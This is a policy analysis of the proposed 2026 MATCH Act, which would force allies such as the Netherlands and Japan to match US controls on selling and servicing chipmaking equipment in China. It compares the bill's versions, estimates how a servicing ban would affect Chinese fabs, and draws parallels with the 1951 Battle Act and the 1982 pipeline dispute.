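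The chipmaking machines already installed in China need constant maintenance and new parts. American companies are not allowed to service advanced Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies still do. McGuire believes China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML. ChinaTalk is less sure, since most of the engineers who do the work are Chinese and could change employers. But it sees no good substitute if the lithography machines themselves fail. Part of what SMIC produced in 2026 therefore depended on services that allied governments had chosen not to restrict.

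## The MATCH Act and the attempt to compel allies, 2026

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to make the Netherlands, Japan and other allies match American controls on chipmaking equipment. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would set allied governments a deadline. If they missed it, the United States would claim jurisdiction over their companies' sales and repairs in China. By 8 December a softened version was in the annual defence bill but had not become law.

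### What allied companies may still do

Suppose an advanced chip factory in Shanghai has an American etching machine and a Dutch immersion scanner. If the etcher breaks down, its American maker needs a US licence to repair it and will probably not get one. ASML can send an engineer to repair the scanner the same day it fails, even if the Dutch government would now refuse to license the sale of that model to China. According to ChinaTalk, Tokyo Electron also services deposition and etching tools in factories known to make advanced chips.

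Dutch and Japanese companies can also still sell these factories tools that their own governments do not list, if the tools fall outside American jurisdiction. *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis by the consultancy Capstone, notes that the difference over servicing persisted despite heavy diplomatic pressure from the Biden administration.

ChinaTalk estimates that servicing tools in China brings in up to 25% of a company's revenue. That seems too high for ASML, which earned about 23% of its 2024 revenue from servicing and upgrades worldwide. Even a much smaller share is a steady income that American competitors have had to give up.

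### The House draft, step by step

The first draft of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), dated 27 March, sets out the procedure most clearly. Its deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law.

By day 60, the head of BIS and the secretary of state send Congress a list of equipment and a list of factories, and they update both every year. A tool belongs on the equipment list if China and the other "countries of concern" do not make it in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Some tools are on the list from the start, including every immersion lithography machine, whatever its overlay accuracy, and the tools that make the vertical connections through a chip that high-bandwidth memory needs.

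The factory list covers advanced plants in China and every plant of certain companies, whatever it makes. These companies include SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and all Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. The list would therefore include SMIC's older factories, which the American rules of October 2022 largely did not cover. Wolf predicted in 2023 that allies would not restrict supplies to Chinese toolmakers, and including them would close that gap.

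Under the MATCH Act, American diplomats would start talks with each "allied supplier country" as soon as the bill becomes law, and the allies would have 150 days to act. The diplomats would ask each country to ban all sales of the listed equipment to China and to adopt a policy of refusing to supply or service the listed factories. Other measures would be acceptable if they had "the same practical effect". The term "allied supplier country" covers any friendly country that produces listed equipment or its components, so it would probably include Germany and South Korea as well as Japan and the Netherlands.

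By day 150 American officials must either certify that all these countries have complied or name those that have not. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if they certify that an ally is taking concrete steps towards matching controls and tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

If a country has not complied by the deadline, American officials must issue regulations that apply American jurisdiction. The regulations must ban sales of listed equipment to China, ban all supplies to the listed factories, and require an American licence for servicing, with a policy of denial. Servicing includes repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice.

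The draft uses every form of jurisdiction that BIS has developed. It covers direct products of American technology, machines containing chips that American tools probably helped to make, and foreign machines with any controlled American content. Under the last of these, a controlled American sensor worth $2,000 would bring a $10 million Japanese machine under American jurisdiction.

Japan, the Netherlands and 31 other countries have been exempt from similar American rules since December 2024. The bill would in effect end that exemption for countries that do not match American policy, including in their licensing decisions.

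The bill would exempt factories in China that exist when it becomes law from the controls on advanced plants and the countrywide ban, as long as a company from outside the countries of concern owns and operates them. Samsung could keep equipping its memory plant in Xi'an, for example. The exemption would end if Samsung sold the plant to a Chinese company, and a new plant would not qualify.

Once an ally has adopted all the required controls, American officials may lift their own controls on exports from that country. If the ally later weakens its rules, the officials must reimpose the American controls within 60 days. The act expires after five years.

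### How the versions differ

The US House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a milder text in April, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The Senate had its own bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

| | House draft, March | House committee text, April | Senate bill, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists due | day 60 | day 90 | day 60 |
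| Allies' deadline | day 150 | day 240 | day 150 |
| Single waiver | up to 90 days | up to 60 days | up to 90 days |
| Sales of listed equipment to China | policy of denial | presumption of denial | policy of denial |
| Servicing | licence, with a policy of denial | licence, with no clear policy | licence, with a policy of denial |
| What extends American jurisdiction | officials cannot certify that all allies match | the same | officials certify that talks with an ally have failed |
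| Expiry | after five years | after five years | none |

If American officials do nothing, the controls take effect under the House texts but not under the Senate bill. The House texts impose them unless officials can certify that allies have complied. The Senate bill requires officials to certify first that they have exhausted diplomacy with a country and that further delay would materially harm national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands could therefore hold off the controls under the Senate bill by saying that talks were still going well. ChinaTalk nonetheless judges the bills to be identical in substance and different mainly in tone, since the Senate bill speaks of "positive incentives" for allies.

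The Senate bill is stricter in other ways. Its zero threshold counts any American content, not only controlled content, so read literally it would cover a machine whose only American part was an ordinary bolt. It also defines how much Chinese production is enough to keep a tool off the list. Chinese makers must be able to meet 75% of demand from the countries of concern with tools of comparable quality.

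The committee text also shortened the House bill's list of equipment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut very deep holes at low temperatures. The text lists immersion lithography, everything under the two main American codes for advanced chipmaking equipment, and any tool for which the United States or an ally already presumes it will deny an export license. The article describes immersion lithography as the only countrywide ban left, but it is only the main category in which the text goes beyond existing bans.

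In June Michael Baumgartner, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, filed a similar text as an amendment to the defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have American officials consult allies when drawing up the lists, and would let the officials send Congress some certifications and reports in confidence. Confidentiality could make agreement with allies easier, as it did with the unpublished understanding of January 2023.

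### From committee to the defence bill

Sponsors often attach other bills to the annual defence bill because Congress nearly always passes it. The House approved its version in July, mainly along party lines, while the Senate's was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks' office, said that senior senators planned to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in the defence bill. The administration had not yet taken a public position on any of the three.

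On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for export controls, signalled support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

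*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the MATCH Act is in that text. McGuire told the reporters that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that companies may now sell to China. Its deadlines and licensing rules may therefore differ from those in the spring texts. The House could vote within days, but the bill would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

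Earlier that day *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, had reported a warning from Democratic senator Ruben Gallego that the MATCH Act might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. Gallego thought the bill was too broad. The release of the text makes a delay less likely but does not rule it out.

### One scanner from enactment to day 240

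Suppose that SMIC has an ASML NXT:2000i immersion scanner, which it received in December 2023, just before Dutch licences for such sales ran out. Suppose also that the MATCH Act becomes law and the Dutch government does not change its rules in response.

| Day | House draft, March | House committee text, April |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | talks begin; ASML may service the scanner | the same |
| 60 | the scanner and the factory are on the lists | no change |
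| 90 | officials brief Congress on the talks | the lists are due |
| 120 | talks continue | officials report to Congress on the talks |
| 150 | officials name the Netherlands or use the waiver | talks continue |
| 240 | with the waiver, officials must now name the Netherlands | officials name the Netherlands or use the waiver |

For up to eight months, ASML could continue to repair and recalibrate the scanner, and SMIC could continue to order spare parts. The March draft requires officials to report on measures against stockpiling only if they use the waiver. This timetable would give SMIC more time to stockpile than it had before the Dutch controls of 2023.

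Neither text sets a date for the regulations that extend American jurisdiction to a named country. Until BIS published them, ASML could lawfully service the scanner, even after day 240. After that, ASML would need an American licence for any work on the machine, even fitting a German lens, because the requirement depends on the machine and the factory, not on the part. Under the March draft, BIS would refuse the licence.

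The committee text is less clear because it requires a licence for servicing without saying how BIS should treat applications. Officials must later certify that they review applications "under the same standard". That could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports, or only that American and allied officials treat applications alike. On the second reading, BIS could approve the repair.

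The Dutch government could prevent all this by matching the American policy, but some measures would be much easier to match than others. In 2023 Japan took 114 days from announcing its equipment controls to putting them into effect, and the Netherlands took 177. The Dutch government could therefore list more machines by ministerial order in roughly the time allowed. A ban on servicing would be harder, because Dutch law restricts citizens' services only when they are connected with weapons of mass destruction. Refusing licences for parts and software would have some of the same effect, but ASML's staff in China could still work with parts already there.

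### Would the scanner stop working?

Supporters of the bill expect the servicing ban to do more damage than the ban on new sales. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a Washington think tank, argues that the servicing ban could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk cites some experts who think China's advanced tools would stop working within a year.

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. But they hire most of these engineers locally, often through subcontractors, and a chipmaker could offer them higher salaries to stay. ASML sends specialists from abroad for some repairs, and their skills would be harder for China to replace.

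Spare parts are a bigger problem than staff. The excimer laser that produces a scanner's light wears out, and an engineer has to replace it. The usual suppliers are Cymer, an American subsidiary of ASML, and the Japanese company Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk finds the bill too vague to tell whether either company could still deliver lasers once ASML had left. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, could try to supply them, and there is already a large trade in unauthorised copies of other parts.

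A factory can also take parts from one machine to repair others, which helps explain why estimates range from one year to several. In an invented example, a factory has 20 scanners, and each year 30% of those still running fail for lack of a part that only ASML can supply. Without substitute parts, 14 scanners are left after one year and about 7 after three. If each scrapped scanner provides parts to repair two others, the factory loses only 10% each year, leaving 18 after one year and about 15 after three.

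The best evidence against a quick collapse is that advanced Chinese factories have kept running even though US companies have needed licences to service them since October 2022. SMIC has also developed a new generation of its process since then. This makes "within a year" a doubtful prediction for etching and deposition tools, although BIS may have licensed some repairs and Japanese machines may have replaced some American ones.

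Lithography leaves less room for error, because SMIC's multi-patterning depends on precise alignment. A scanner that slowly lost its accuracy could still make ordinary chips but would spoil a growing share of advanced ones. A servicing ban would therefore most plausibly reduce output and raise costs over several years, with the worst losses in the most advanced chips.

The ban could also hurt buyers outside China. CSIS notes that CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's equipment, and that any disruption to them would raise memory prices during a shortage it expects to last well into the 2030s. American cloud companies and makers of consumer electronics would then pay more.

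### The allies' objections and the sponsors' replies

The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act mainly on grounds of sovereignty. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported in November that the government had formally rejected the bill, also citing the economic risk to ASML. The government told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December to try to stop the bill.

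Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, took a similar position in early December. According to IO+, he said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another. Japan has as much reason to object, since the bill could affect Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon, but its government has not campaigned against it as publicly as the Dutch government has.

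ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is close to its total sales in China, which made up 27% of its €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €8.8 billion (roughly $10 billion). The actual loss would probably be smaller, because ASML could still sell older dry machines to Chinese factories that are not on the list.

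The sponsors answer that the present arrangement is unfair to American companies. Senator Pete Ricketts said it "puts American companies last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). He also argued that Beijing easily evades controls on named companies by using front companies, and that a countrywide ban would prevent this. Baumgartner says the aim is to keep the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment out of China.

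Supporters can answer the sovereignty objection in part by pointing out that an ally that matches the controls keeps its own licensing system. But the ally would have to refuse whatever Washington refuses. Sjoerdsma argues that the Dutch government should decide what Dutch companies may export, and it would not have that choice if it had to follow U.S. refusals.

Supporters also say that Washington has already tried negotiation. ChinaTalk adds that the Netherlands and Japan have implicitly accepted American jurisdiction where it helps stop smuggling through other countries. But accepting American help enforcing a Dutch ban is different from accepting an American ban on something that Dutch law allows.

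The bill's sponsors have not ruled out persuasion. Andy Kim, a Democratic co-sponsor in the Senate, stressed diplomacy, and the Senate bill calls an agreement reached with "positive incentives" the best and most lasting solution. The bill does not specify or fund these incentives. One example of such a bargain is Washington's deal with Taiwan, which combined a lower tariff with a promise to align export controls.

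A companion bill, the STRIDE Act, relies on coordination with allies. The MATCH Act also begins with talks, so the two approaches differ mainly in what happens if talks fail. When controls are coordinated, allied governments defend them as their own and enforce them with their own customs officers, and China has less reason to treat them as American interference. But an ally can decline without penalty. Coordination produced the Dutch and Japanese lists of 2023, but more than three years later it had not produced a ban on servicing.

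A deadline would give allied governments more to lose by refusing, but it could also discourage them from cooperating early. If a government restricts one more type of machine now, Washington may treat that as the starting point for further demands. The release clause reduces this problem only slightly, because it says American officials "may" lift their controls on an ally that complies but does not require them to.

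### What happened in 1951 and 1982

Congress tried to compel allies in a similar way at the start of the Cold War. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act after Representative Laurie Battle, threatened to end American aid to any country that knowingly allowed strategic exports to the Soviet bloc. The cut-off was mandatory for exports of weapons and nuclear materials, but the president could continue aid to a country that allowed exports of other strategic goods, such as oil and important machinery, if ending the aid would clearly harm American security.

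Presidents used that exception and never cut off aid to a European ally under the act. When Denmark delivered an oil tanker to the Soviet Union in 1952 under an earlier agreement, President Truman let American aid to Denmark continue. American negotiators could still cite the threat in CoCom during the Korean War, but the threat lost force as aid to Europe shrank.

The Battle Act suggests that a threat from Congress can help diplomats if the president can choose not to carry it out. The Senate's version of the MATCH Act gives the president more room to make that choice than the House versions do. The comparison is imperfect because European governments in 1951 already belonged to a committee with agreed lists, and because they risked losing American aid, whereas under the MATCH Act allied governments would lose control over their own companies' sales.

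The pipeline dispute of 1982 is closer to the MATCH Act in its legal method. In December 1981, after the Polish government imposed martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. In June 1982, he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American technology under licence.

European governments told their companies to carry on. France ordered the subsidiary of an American company to deliver its compressors, and Britain forbade several companies to obey the American ban. In September a court in The Hague rejected the American claim of jurisdiction over a Dutch subsidiary of an American company and ordered the subsidiary to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union. Washington imposed export bans on several European companies, then backed down in November. Reagan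 presented the retreat as part of an agreement with allies on trade with the East, but France denied joining one.

ChinaTalk gives two reasons why the MATCH Act might cause less trouble than Reagan's 1982 pipeline order. Washington has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for years, so the bill would not surprise them as the order surprised the Europeans. European leaders also considered the pipeline vital to their energy supply, whereas the bill threatens only some companies' income. ChinaTalk expects allies to see the bill as minor compared with their other disputes with Washington. But ASML matters more to the Netherlands than the second reason implies, and a Dutch minister's trip to Washington to fight the bill suggests that the Dutch government does not consider it minor.

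Washington has a stronger technological advantage than it did in 1982, when the French company Alsthom already had a licence to make General Electric's turbine rotors and could continue without further American help. ASML still depends on American light sources, which Washington could withhold if the Dutch government ordered the company to keep servicing Chinese scanners. But withholding them would also harm American chipmakers, which buy the same machines, so Washington would find it hard to do.

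The EU now has a permanent version of the European response to the pipeline ban. A 1996 regulation forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws it lists, including American sanctions on Cuba. If the European Commission added the MATCH Act to that list, ASML could not comply with both the act and European law. Withdrawing its engineers could also expose it to claims under China's April 2026 regulations against foreign jurisdiction.

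In 1982 the president could end the dispute by withdrawing his own order. The MATCH Act would bind the president by law. ChinaTalk considers this an advantage in talks with Beijing, because American negotiators could say they had no power to lift the controls. The same constraint would apply in talks with The Hague and Tokyo. An administration that wanted to settle with an ally could interpret "the same practical effect" generously or enforce the rules loosely, but it could not repeal them.
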